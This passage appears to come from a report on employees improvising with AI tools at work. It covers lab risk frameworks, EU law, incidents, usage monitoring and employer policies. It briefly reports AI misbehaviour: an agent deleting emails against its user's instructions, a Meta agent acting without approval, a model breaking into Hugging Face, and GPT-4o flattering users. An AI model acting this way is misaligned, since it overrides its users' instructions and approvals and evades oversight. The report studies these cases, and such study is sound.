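On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement about safeguards from training to release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company now monitors its models across most internal and external uses. This monitoring might detect some unusual uses by customers, but OpenAI organises its safeguards for released models around misuse and misalignment "at scale". When the clerk in the invented housing office has a chatbot sort tenants' letters, she means no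 harm and the chatbot has no hidden goal, so a monitor built to detect misuse or misalignment would be unlikely to flag her.

### The clerk's letters and OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if it creates a risk that passes five tests. The clerk's sorting shows how these tests would apply to an improvised use. One version of the example covers only her office, where a buried letter about gas could lead to an explosion. In the other, 10,000 housing offices sort their letters the same way, and each has one resulting death every five years, for a total of 2,000 deaths a year. The figures are invented and deliberately pessimistic.

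| Test | One office | 10,000 offices |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: there is a traceable route from the capability to severe harm | No, because the route leads to a few deaths, not thousands | Yes, if the deaths are added together |
| Measurable: tests of the model closely track the potential for harm | No | No |
| Severe: thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars | No | Yes, if the deaths are added together |
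| Net new: the outcome was not possible with the tools of 2021, at that scale or cost | No, because a tired clerk could have missed the letter in 2021 | Arguable, because one model could make the same mistake everywhere |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can remedy it | Yes, because an explosion is immediate | Probably not, because offices could change their practice after the first deaths |

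A lab could measure how accurately a chatbot ranks letters, but the danger depends on whether anyone still reads the letters ranked lowest. If the chatbot became more accurate, more clerks might stop reading them, so a better accuracy score could come with more harm or less, depending on the office.

Harm that builds up in small amounts will usually fail one of the last column's two tests, suddenness and severity. One office's mistake is sudden but too small to count as severe. When mistakes across many offices add up to severe harm, that harm arrives slowly enough for people to intervene. OpenAI's second framework addresses accumulation more directly, since its figures apply to "a single incident".

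OpenAI designed the tests to find sudden disasters that nobody could repair afterwards, and they exclude the clerk's case for reasons most people would accept. However, a harm that doesn't meet the tests can still be large.

Even a failure that fits one of the listed categories can be too small for a framework to cover. OpenAI's second framework defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This fairly describes Summer Yue's trouble with the agent in her inbox, but a few hundred deleted emails fall far below the framework's threshold.

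### Warnings outside the frameworks

The labs had described much of the danger from ordinary use before most of the incidents happened. OpenAI published a *system card*, a document about a model's behaviour and risks, alongside GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, three days after Samsung's chip division unblocked ChatGPT. The card has a section on over-reliance, which it defines as users trusting and depending on the model so much that mistakes go unnoticed and oversight suffers.

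OpenAI warned that people would challenge a model's answers less often as errors became harder to detect and general trust grew, so false statements could become more dangerous as a model became more truthful. It also reported early signs that GPT-4's hedging might make people trust it more, because they took the caution as evidence of reliability. OpenAI urged developers who built products on GPT-4 to tell users about the model's limits.

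Another part of the card describes a tester who connected GPT-4 to tools for searching chemical literature and finding suppliers. The system found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The drug was a benign starting point, but OpenAI noted that the same steps could find alternatives to dangerous compounds. It concluded that developers had to consider a model together with the systems around it. This principle applies to Meta's March incident with little adjustment.

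Usage policies are more specific than system cards. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibits customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including housing, law enforcement and essential government services. The policy arguably covers the clerk's urgency ranking, but she would have to read it and recognise that the ranking is a high-stakes decision.

Anthropic's usage policy requires review by a qualified professional and disclosure of AI involvement when AI output is used in areas such as law, healthcare and housing. Since September 2025, these requirements have applied only to output that goes to consumers. They would cover a chatbot that advises tenants directly, but probably not an AI-generated ranking that a clerk uses internally.

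In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says it adds monitoring and enforcement to its products and uses automated and manual analysis to look for misuse and "emergent risks". The term "emergent risks" is broad enough to include improvised use, but it does not commit OpenAI to any particular response to such use.

A warning in a system card also may not reach the people who use the product. OpenAI addressed its advice on over-reliance mainly to developers, but Samsung's engineers and the Victorian child protection worker used the product directly. Planners at their employers could have used the warning, but they were not required to read it.

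### How EU law divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer than any lab's framework to naming improvised use. It defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use of an AI system that departs from its intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The definition does not require intent to harm. A nurse who scans a spare barcode from her sleeve would be a good example if her scanner were an AI system.

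A system's intended purpose is the use that its provider, the company that places it on the market, specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, the provider must assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. It must address those risks as far as it reasonably can through design or information, and tell deployers about them.

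The deployer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. An employer must also tell workers before it uses such a system in the workplace.

A general chatbot does not fit this scheme well. If its provider advertises it for almost any text, ranking letters may be an intended use rather than misuse. The ranking is also probably not high-risk under the Act, so the provider's duty to study misuse would not apply, nor would most of the deployer's duties.

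If the clerk asked the same chatbot which applicants qualify for housing assistance, that use would probably be high-risk. An organisation that makes a general-purpose system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the provider's legal duties, so the council could acquire them through one clerk's experiment. The council might reply that it never authorised the use. The Act defines a deployer as a body using a system "under its authority", and it is debatable whether that includes a use the employer knew nothing about.

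The Act regulates the underlying models separately. Labs with the most capable models must assess *systemic risks*, which arise from those models' capabilities, significantly affect the EU and can spread widely. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how to comply. It has four categories of risk, which OpenAI's second framework also uses. Signatories must also look for systemic risks outside these categories, and should consider a model's tendency to hallucinate as one source. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused.

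In effect, the lab handles large risks from the model, the provider handles risks from the product, and the employer handles risks from how its staff use it. The lab must give technical information to companies that build products with its model, but it has no duty to brief a council that only buys a subscription. As adopted, the EU AI Act required both providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to use it. This is probably the provision most relevant to a council clerk who improvises with an AI tool. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed softening it and postponing the Act's high-risk rules.

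The Act did not govern the incidents at Samsung, at CISA, in Victoria or in Birmingham, all of which happened outside the EU.

### What the makers had foreseen

The next table lists eight incidents and what the tool's maker seems to have known before each one. "Foreseen" again means described specifically enough for a planner to choose a safeguard. The last column names the party that was left to prevent the harm in practice, whether or not it was able to.

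| Incident | Kind of harm foreseen? | This use foreseen? | Who was responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations in New York, 2023 | Yes, OpenAI had said that ChatGPT could give plausible wrong answers | Probably, since research and drafting are obvious uses | The lawyers |
| Samsung's source code, 2023 | Yes, OpenAI warned users against entering confidential material | Yes, repairing code is a standard use | Samsung, which relied on its engineers |
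| Child protection report in Victoria, 2023 | Partly, since over-reliance is a broad description of a mistake about what a toy meant | Only in outline | The department |
| Files uploaded at CISA, 2025 | Yes | Yes | CISA and its parent department |
| Invented football match, 2025 | Yes | Web research, yes; police intelligence, unclear | West Midlands Police |
| Summer Yue's inbox, 2026 | Yes, agents that ignore instructions are a familiar problem | Yes, managing email is a main use of OpenClaw | Unclear, because the user, the project and the model's supplier each controlled a part |
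| Data exposure at Meta, 2026 | Wrong advice, yes | No sign that anyone had considered the agent, the forum and the access system together | Meta, as both maker and employer |
| Public sales dashboard on ChatGPT Sites, 2026 | Yes, new sites are private by default | Yes | The person who published it, and an employer that may not have known of it |

In nearly every row, the maker knew about the kind of harm, and most of the uses were foreseeable, at least in general terms. Meta's incident is the clearest candidate for something nobody had thought of, but the only evidence for this is that Meta has not published any sign of having considered it.

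The table gives less support to the idea of a division of labour, which works only if the party left with the task has the information and the means to carry it out. Samsung had no business version of ChatGPT to buy in March 2023, the Victorian department could not see what its staff typed, and the company with the public dashboard may not have known about it. CISA and the New York lawyers did have the means, and the lawyers needed only to look up the cases.

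The table also includes only incidents that somebody noticed and described, which biases the result toward familiar harms. People recognise a leaked file or a fake citation quickly because they already know such things happen. A harm no one had imagined would be harder to spot, and even harder to connect with AI, so the table cannot rule out a blind spot for such harms.

### Reasons to leave workplace harm out

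Anthropic makes a serious argument for a short list. A lab has a limited number of people who can assess dangerous capabilities, and time they spend on misfiled letters leaves less for biological weapons. OpenAI similarly says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

The two groups of harm also call for different institutions. A privacy regulator investigated the Victorian report, a judge penalised the New York lawyers, and Parliament and the police inspectorate examined the football match. These responses were slow and came after the event, but people could still correct the record and change the rules. A pandemic caused by an engineered virus may leave no comparable opportunity, and no regulator is in place to deal with it if the labs don't.

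Labs also lack the necessary knowledge. Von Hippel's work on sticky information suggests that a lab would struggle to write a threat model for a housing office even if it wanted to. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether an output is harmful often depends on information the model does not have. The same persuasive email, for example, can be used for marketing or fraud. They conclude that the main defences should often be outside the model. Their argument is mostly about deliberate misuse, but it applies at least as well to the clerk's improvisation.

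AI labs already struggle to manage the risks they have identified. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. This could be evidence that predicting capabilities is a poor basis for planning, as a critic might argue, or it could equally be a reason not to give the same team many smaller problems.

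### Harms that severity tests can miss

The opposing argument is that a method that selects risks by capability and severity will keep missing harms that arise from use, accumulation or combination, even if the people applying it are capable and well informed.

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe criticize the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse because both categories focus on the last step before the harm, where the technology malfunctioned or someone used it badly. They add *structural risk*, which comes from how a technology changes the conditions people act in. In the housing office, the last step is a chatbot ranking a letter too low. A structural account would include the 140 unread letters, and perhaps a council decision to cut clerks because the chatbot made them faster.

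*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposes three layers of testing. The first tests what the model produces, the second what happens when people use it, and the third its effects on institutions and society. The paper also reviews existing evaluations, most of which tested the model alone. A test at the second layer might give 50 clerks a backlog of letters and a chatbot, then count how many letters the clerks no longer read themselves. It would need volunteers and several days, whereas a lab can run a capability test overnight.

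OpenAI's measurability test may keep a risk off its list because earlier lists left it out, since what a lab can measure depends partly on which measurements it has funded. OpenAI still has good reason to require that risks be measurable, because a threshold that nobody can test is of little use.

In *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that even the gravest outcomes need not come from a single event. Smaller disruptions could gradually weaken institutions until a shock they would once have survived brings them down. The argument is speculative, and nothing that happened in Birmingham or Victoria comes close to such a collapse. Still, it is a reason to doubt that one can safely discard small harms before looking for catastrophic ones.

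Anthropic's criteria leave some room for small harms that add up. Its February report explains "expected" damage as the size of each potential harm multiplied by its probability, then added up across harms. If, to use invented figures, 50 million employees each caused $2,000 of damage a year by trusting AI output too much, the total would be $100 billion. That is twice the expected annual cost of a $5 trillion catastrophe with a 1 percent chance of happening in a given year. The calculation alone therefore doesn't exclude workplace harm, though there are good arguments for adding other considerations to it, such as that companies can absorb a $2,000 loss, that the same tools save them money, and that some catastrophes are beyond recovery.

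Whether OpenAI's frameworks covered persuasion depended on who set the criteria for inclusion, though the risk stayed much the same. The first version of the Preparedness Framework tracked a model's ability to persuade people. OpenAI dropped the category in 2025 because it did not fit the new criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the reasoning "entirely unpersuasive" and argued that a preparedness framework exists to track risks long before they become problems. OpenAI has since included harmful manipulation in a separate framework it wrote to meet legal requirements.

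OpenAI says in its framework that many manipulation risks are better handled by monitoring after release than by testing a model beforehand. If a framework can include risks on those terms, being hard to test in advance is not enough reason to leave out improvised use, and labs would have to justify the omission by the scale of the risk.

The evidence fits deliberate exclusion of single incidents like those at Samsung and in Victoria much better than a failure to foresee them. The labs acknowledged such harms and left them to others, sometimes to employers who could do little about them. The case for a systematic blind spot is stronger for harm that comes from many small uses or from several approved tools used together. Three labs share this omission, it follows from how they choose risks, and no usage policy clearly requires anyone to add up the small losses or examine the combinations.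 The labs may be doing this work privately, which would change that conclusion.

Critics have suggested ways to look for more risks while keeping the labs' short list. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) borrows from aviation and nuclear power, and recommends open-ended testing to find risks that nobody has yet listed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) counts biased outputs as well as cyberattacks among frontier AI's risks, a broader scope than the labs use. Open-ended tests would still have to resemble real work. Security experts told to find something dangerous will probably try to make a chatbot describe a weapon, and may not think to paste in 140 letters from tenants and leave it unattended, as an employee might.

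## How AI labs learn about uses they did not plan for

Testers who have never worked in a housing office are unlikely to anticipate the clerk's 140 letters, but the company that runs her chatbot receives all of them. AI labs can study such records to learn what people do with their models. They also survey and interview users, release new features gradually and collect complaints. These methods give labs good information about the tasks people bring to AI, but much less about what happens at work afterwards.

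### How Clio groups conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in millions of conversations without having staff read them. The system is meant partly to find uses and risks that nobody at the lab had thought of ("unknown unknowns"). Ordinary safety tests are poor at finding these because they cover only the problems that someone thought to test for.

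If the clerk's Monday request were in the sample, Clio would process it in five steps:

1. An AI model notes the conversation's main features, such as its language and the task, and leaves out private details. The task might become "rank tenants' letters by urgency".
2. The software converts each task description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups descriptions whose numbers are close together.
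3. A model reads examples from each group and writes a title and a summary.
4. The software arranges thousands of groups under broader headings, so the letters might end up under "office correspondence".
5. An analyst browses the results as a map or a list, and can highlight the groups in which Claude most often refused to help, for instance.

In a test, Clio sorted 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics into categories with 94 percent accuracy. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so expense is hardly an obstacle to using it.

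To protect privacy, Clio normally discards any group with too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes summaries that still contain private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size.

This protection limits what a lab can discover. If a lab analyses one in every 100 conversations, a clerk who sorts 20 batches a month would appear in the sample about once every five months, and Clio would discard a group that small. If clerks in 10,000 offices did the same, the monthly sample would contain about 2,000 of these conversations, easily enough to form their own group. Clio is therefore better suited to detecting small harms that add up across many workplaces, which the labs' risk frameworks tend to miss, than a single serious mistake. But an analyst would see only a group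 of people ranking letters, which looks harmless, and someone would still have to think of asking whether anyone reads the lowest-ranked letters.

Most of the surprises that Tamkin and colleagues describe involved deliberate abuse. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts, which Anthropic removed. For safety investigations like this one, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and can trace results to individual accounts.

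Clio also showed that Anthropic's automatic misuse detectors had often wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV, possibly because CVs contain so many personal details.

Anthropic's published monitoring still concentrates on people who mean harm. Its September 2026 threat intelligence report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tracks "actors observed to be abusing AI" (Anthropic, 2026), a description that does not fit an employee who trusts a bad answer.

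### What usage studies reveal about work

The labs publish more about ordinary work in their economic research. In the latest edition of its Economic Index, published in June, Anthropic (2026) replaced its seven-day samples with a small daily sample and began classifying what each conversation produced. Among work conversations in its chat product and in Cowork, which handles longer tasks, 20 percent produced documents or reports, 9 percent explanations and 7 percent email drafts. These categories reveal little about risk, because the child protection report in Victoria and a staff newsletter would both count as documents.

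For the same edition, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to a sample of up to 20 of each user's sessions. Managers made up 23 percent of the respondents, but only 4 percent of sessions involved management tasks. A lab that guessed people's jobs from their conversations would therefore have overlooked many managers, who in the Melbourne survey were more likely than other employees to use AI at work. About 30 percent of the respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, so they were not typical workers.

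OpenAI has measured something closer to improvisation. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) examined more than 800,000 work-related messages from American ChatGPT users in eight occupational groups, including sales, finance and law. A model matched each message to an activity in a US government database of occupations, and the researchers then checked whether that activity was normally part of the sender's job.

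Of the messages studied, 16.8 percent concerned another occupation's work, 21.8 percent concerned the sender's own, and 61.5 percent concerned generic tasks such as writing emails. Excluding generic tasks, 43.5 percent concerned another occupation's work. Among people with a typical volume of messages, such use was slightly more common in the smallest workspaces, perhaps because people there had no specialist to ask.

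Work outside one's occupation isn't always improvised, since a small firm may ask a salesperson to write its advertisements. Improvised use can also fall within a person's job, as it did for the child protection worker. The percentages are therefore only a rough guide to how often employees improvise with AI.

The study may also provide evidence of shadow AI. Chin and Richmond took people's occupations from ChatGPT Business, a version for organisations, but their messages from their individual accounts. Many people who had access to a business account were apparently also doing work through a personal one. Some may have had their employer's permission, or may have sent the messages before the employer subscribed. The others' use would meet the definition of shadow AI, and OpenAI is in a better position than their employers to count them.

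In September, OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) followed up with evidence that such tasks can become routine. The research covered more than 1.5 million messages from April to July, according to the Chinese financial news service 财联社 (*OpenAI最新研究*, 2026). Among about 6,200 workers whom OpenAI tracked, cross-occupation tasks they had tried before rose from 13.1 to 25.9 percent of their work with AI. Some of that rise may come from the method, because the longer OpenAI tracks a worker, the more tasks count as tried before.

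A comparison between workers is more convincing. Those who had used ChatGPT for a particular cross-occupation task one month had a 23.6 percent chance of doing so again the next, compared with 8.4 percent for similar workers who hadn't. There were also slight signs of copying, as in the housing office. When somebody at a workplace already used ChatGPT for such a task, 3.1 percent of colleagues did so the following month, compared with 2.5 percent elsewhere. But colleagues may have started independently because they were given similar work.

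An independent survey suggests that chat logs can make work look more uniform than it is. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of American workers for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* and concluded that measures based on these logs tend to put too many conversations into generic categories that span many occupations. The clerk's request could easily be labelled "organise correspondence", which would hide that she was deciding which tenants to help first.

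Interviews can recover some of that context. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews across 58 companies that use Claude and includes a section on experimentation that starts with employees. An interviewer can ask why someone adopted a method and who checks the results. But people may be reluctant to describe a serious mistake to their company's AI supplier.

### Surprises after a release

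Labs can also limit the consequences of unplanned uses by releasing a model or feature in stages. A lab might first give it to a few testers, then to a small share of users, and watch for problems before making it available to everyone. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, an early language model, by publishing progressively larger versions over nine months in 2019.

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. It had tested the feature beforehand but recognised that it could not anticipate every risk, so it monitored the launch by running Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude used a computer. Tamkin and colleagues say that the results helped staff refine safeguards and act against some accounts, but they don't name a danger that the lab had failed to foresee.

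After a failed update in 2025, OpenAI named a specific use of ChatGPT that it had not fully recognised, although the case concerned consumers, not employees. On 25 April it released a version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and could encourage their anger or impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company's postmortem that May, said the use was deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier.

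The update had passed through several of the usual checks, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured flattery, and the company went ahead. OpenAI thought a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have contributed to the flattery. People may rate an answer higher when it agrees with them, so collecting more of these ratings could have made the problem worse.

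OpenAI already had records of people asking for personal advice but, like the engineers who knew that the factory used solder paste, it had underestimated the importance of what it knew. It promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release and to add an opt-in testing phase for users.

Users' complaints helped reveal the flattery because users could see it on the screen. Complaints are less useful when an answer looks right. The clerk thought the ranking was sensible, so she had nothing to report until someone opened the letter about gas on Thursday. Even then, she would probably have told her manager, not the lab. Labs also pay outsiders to report flaws, but Anthropic described its scheme in 2024 as a way to find tricks for bypassing safeguards, and the clerk never tried to bypass any.

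A lab's monitoring can also stop without anyone noticing. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed that some safeguards and logging had not run for eleven months on its human-feedback platforms, where people talk to its models to help improve them. The cause was a configuration failure, not employee improvisation.

### What a lab cannot see

Most published usage studies cover personal accounts. Tamkin and colleagues excluded business customers from their results on how people use Claude. OpenAI's public data on ChatGPT also describes consumers. In *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), OpenAI extended this data to 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries.

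Labs can still learn something about business use. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used an automated process to analyse how people use OpenAI's agent Codex, including through organisations' accounts. It found that Codex's active users had increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that growth was fastest outside software development. Anthropic had already run Clio, for its safety investigations, on some traffic from businesses that connect directly to its models. It excluded certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations whose contracts prevent it from keeping their data.

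Such contracts protect an employer's secrets, but they also leave the lab with little to examine later. An employer that moves its staff from personal accounts to an approved business service can usually see more of what they do, while the lab may see less. By April 2026, Anthropic had finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Keeping more data would help a lab investigate problems, but a break-in could then expose more of its customers' information.

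Even a complete record of a conversation does not show what happens after the user copies the answer somewhere else. Chin and Richmond could not tell whether people used ChatGPT's output, how good it was or whether a specialist checked it. Tamkin and colleagues likewise say that Clio cannot show what people do after a conversation. Most of the harm from improvised use happens then, when a report goes to court or a letter stays unopened.

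Some tasks also pass through several companies' products, as the recorded meeting at Samsung did, so no single company can see the whole process. If an employee downloads a model and runs it on a laptop, as some technical staff at Australian infrastructure operators had done, the model's maker normally receives no record of its use.

When a person writes with an agent such as Claude Code, a lab learns less about what they thought of each draft. In Anthropic's June index, the median conversation had 13 rounds of discussion when people wrote a blog post or article with Claude's chat product or Cowork, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. But an agent's record may include the files it changed and the commands it ran, which a chatbot's record would not.

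### Victoria and Birmingham from the provider's side

In the child protection case in Victoria, the worker used a personal ChatGPT account, so OpenAI probably held the text that the department couldn't see. A system like Clio, which Anthropic described a year later, might have found a group of conversations about drafting child protection reports if enough people elsewhere were doing the same. That would have been a useful warning because the task has high stakes.

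An automated check might have caught the mistake about the toy, if the worker's notes described what the father had done with it. But OpenAI could not have seen that a manager signed the report or that it went to court. OpenAI may not have known who employed the worker either, in which case it could have warned only the worker.

In Birmingham, the intelligence manager's Copilot search would have been much harder for Microsoft to notice. If the manager asked only when Maccabi Tel Aviv had last played in Britain, the question would have looked like one from a football fan. Microsoft could have estimated how often Copilot invents matches by comparing a sample of its answers with published results, but the company would not have known that this answer would end up in a police document unless the manager mentioned it.

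A stored copy of the conversation might still have spared Parliament two wrong explanations later, if the force had known to ask for it.

### Incident databases and press reports

Public databases collect cases from many companies, including some that no single lab could find in its own records. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, which has human editors, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both rely heavily on news coverage, and this affects their entries, such as those on the March data exposure at Meta.

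The AI Incident Database bases its entry on one article from The Verge, which was partly second-hand. The entry uses words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly", but a researcher who only counts entries would miss these qualifications. The entry also lists Meta's users among those allegedly harmed, although Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data.

An AI system summarized and classified the event in *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, an entry in the OECD's monitor. The summary attributes the incident to an agent that gave bad advice and acted without approval, but it omits the employee who followed the advice, so a researcher studying how employees rely on AI could easily miss the case. The explanation of the classification also refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", but Meta had only compared its in-house agent with OpenClaw. The OECD warns that the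 monitor does not represent its official views.

Press coverage also determines which cases get into a database. Reporters are more likely to cover a "rogue" agent at Meta than a misfiled letter at a council. They learned about the CISA, Meta and Birmingham cases from insiders or internal documents, and most workplaces have no journalist asking about them. A rise in entries may mean that AI is causing more harm or that newspapers have become more interested in it. The databases are therefore much better evidence that something can happen than of how often it does.

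The AI Incident Database accepts some events that have had no press coverage. It calls them "variants", and they must have the same causes, harms and AI system as an incident already listed. An employer could use this to add a case too ordinary for a newspaper to report. But the database groups variants under the first incident, so someone who counted only incidents would count one misfiled letter and 500 similar ones as a single incident.

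Finding related cases can be difficult too. The Meta page suggests incidents with similar wording, and its first suggestions are Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, an Uber car killing a pedestrian and a collection of Tesla crashes. None of these would help someone looking for cases where employees followed an AI system's bad advice.

In the United States, NASA collects confidential reports of aviation mistakes and near misses, including ones that never reach the news, from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if people report them promptly. An employee who has improvised with a chatbot often has no such protection and may have good reason to keep quiet.

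## Bans, approved tools and detection compared

An employer can question its staff about a mistake and change its rules within days, which a lab cannot easily do. Employers may ban or block AI tools, buy an approved tool, rely on training and disclosure, or install software to detect unapproved tools, and many combine several of these. Nobody seems to have published a trial that gave similar workplaces different rules and compared the results, so the evidence consists of surveys, case studies, one calculation and one small software test.

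### Written bans and technical blocks

An employer may ban AI tools only in its written policy, or may also block the websites on its computers. Bans had not disappeared by 2025, although Axios' *Secret chatbot use causes workplace rifts* (2025) reported that blanket bans were gone because AI companies now sold business versions that could protect confidential material. The Victorian order that blocked AI tools for child protection staff was in force at the time, and Meta and several South Korean companies banned or restricted OpenClaw in early 2026.

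Employers can block AI tools only on equipment they control. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) describes an employee of an American community bank who used a personal account and device to upload customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank reported the event to the US securities regulator in May 2026, blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to its data. A block on the bank's computers would not have stopped someone using a personal device. Tighter access might have prevented the upload if the employee did not need all those records.

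A block that employees can get around can still reduce use, because some people will not bother to retype a long document on a phone. The number who give up is unknown. Managers at Australian infrastructure operators told CSIRO that blocks were easy to get around, but they could not have counted the employees who didn't try.

### The "bring your own AI" model

Bello and Hastings tried to calculate how much protection different policies give. They define "bring your own AI" as the form of shadow AI in which employees use personal accounts. They first reviewed 24 research studies and six frameworks or standards, and sorted the risks into six categories. Fourteen of the studies examined data exposure, 11 compliance, ten the employer's loss of oversight, and nine hallucination and other unreliable output. Six covered intellectual property and confidentiality, and six covered bias. These counts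 don't measure how often each problem occurs, and one person did all the categorizing.

The model has five levels of "maturity". Each level is scored by how many of seven kinds of technical control the employer has, such as software that stops sensitive files from leaving, a filter for websites, or limits on who can open what. The score goes into a formula:

remaining gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.90 × controls in use ÷ 7)

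The gap is roughly the share of the necessary protection that an employer cannot enforce when staff use their own accounts. It is not the probability of a leak. An employer at the third level has three of the seven controls, so its gap is:

0.77 × (1 − 0.90 × 3/7) ≈ 0.47

| Level | What the employer has | Technical controls | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prohibition | A written ban | 0 of 7 | 0.77 |
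| 2. Awareness | Informal guidance and limited scanning for sensitive data | 1 of 7 | 0.67 |
| 3. Guardrails | An approved tool, training, leak prevention and a web filter | 3 of 7 | 0.47 |
| 4. Integrated | Named people responsible, human checks on output, and controls on cloud services and access | 6 of 7 | 0.18 |
| 5. Optimised | All of the above, with continuous monitoring and a culture of reporting mistakes | 7 of 7 | 0.08 |

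Bello and Hastings define the baseline as their first level, which is prohibition, so their conclusion that prohibition leaves risk close to the baseline largely follows from the definition. They also count no technical controls under prohibition, although one of the seven controls is a web filter that can block AI sites. An employer that enforced its ban with such a filter would have one control and a gap of 0.67.

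The main inputs are assumptions. To get 0.77, Bello and Hastings judged for themselves how many of the risks existing frameworks cover, then assumed that an employer can enforce a quarter of that coverage on personal accounts. They also assumed that all seven controls together close 90 percent of the gap (the 0.90) and that every control counts equally. When they varied the enforceable share from 0.15 to 0.40, the gap under prohibition ranged from 0.63 to 0.86. They acknowledge that their formula guarantees that the gap shrinks as controls are added.

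They acknowledge this and call the model directional rather than empirical. They also left training, accountability and the supply of an approved tool out of the calculation because they had no defensible way to weight these factors. The calculation therefore cannot show whether a good approved tool is more effective than a filter.

Canale and Soulis nevertheless cite the result to support their statement that prohibition alone does not solve the problem. They may well be right, but the statement itself is not evidence. A better reason to think so is that a ban leaves the employee with the same task and deadline. The Melbourne survey's figures on bans fit that explanation, although they are weak evidence.

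### Supplying an approved tool

Many employees had no approved tool to switch to. Fortune (2025) describes a report from MIT's Project NANDA in which workers at more than 90 percent of companies used personal chatbots for daily tasks, while only 40 percent of companies had official subscriptions. At least half of the companies must therefore have had staff using personal chatbots but no official subscription. A company counts towards the 90 percent even if few of its staff use personal chatbots, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people do.

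Employees don't always switch to a tool their employer buys. At the Australian operators, staff kept their old habits after Copilot arrived. The quality of the official tool may also have mixed effects. Liu, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate AI Inadequacy and Employee Shadow Generative AI Usage*, surveyed 340 full-time employees. Those with inadequate company AI were more frustrated with it but less afraid of falling behind in adopting AI, and the two emotions had different implications for unapproved use. A better tool might relieve the frustration but make staff more anxious to keep up.

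The Victorian department accepted that even a secure, approved tool can give wrong answers. Supplying one may also lead more people to find new uses for AI, as the housing clerk did. A business subscription is probably the most useful single purchase for an employer worried about confidential files, but it leaves most of the problem unsolved for an employer worried about a misleading court report.

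### Training, disclosure and the fear of blame

Training can cover skills that a subscription doesn't provide, such as checking an answer against the original notes. But Bello and Hastings cite survey evidence that a majority of employees use unapproved tools despite knowing the policy, so explaining it again would probably change little. Practice on examples from their own jobs might help more.

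A July 2026 amendment to the AI Act weakened European employers' legal duty to provide training. Canale and Soulis explain that the Act now requires employers only to take measures that support the development of their staff's AI literacy.

Disclosure rules have a different weakness, because they require people to admit something that may count against them. Axios reports research from Duke University in which people who used generative AI faced "negative judgments about their competence and motivation from others". People who often used AI were less likely to think a job candidate who used it was lazy. Under the same rule, a team may therefore disclose more if its manager openly uses AI.

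In July 2023, Simon B, a security researcher at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advised organisations in *Spotlight on shadow IT* not to reprimand staff found using shadow IT. If one person is blamed or punished, colleagues will be reluctant to mention their own unapproved practices, and the organisation will know even less about them. The advice was to find out what the person needed and provide an approved service that meets that need.

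The NCSC applied similar thinking to AI on 7 September 2026, when it advised organisations to reduce shadow AI rather than try to eliminate it (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*). David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, said, "Organizations can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools". He recommended setting clear limits and talking openly with staff about which tools they would like to use.

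According to the guidance, employees will keep adopting new services before anyone has assessed them where security policies don't meet business needs. The NCSC also warned that an attacker who exploits a flaw in an agent could gain access to the same data, services and privileges as the agent. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* quotes the NCSC's advice that individuals keep using AI but think about which service they are using before sharing data.

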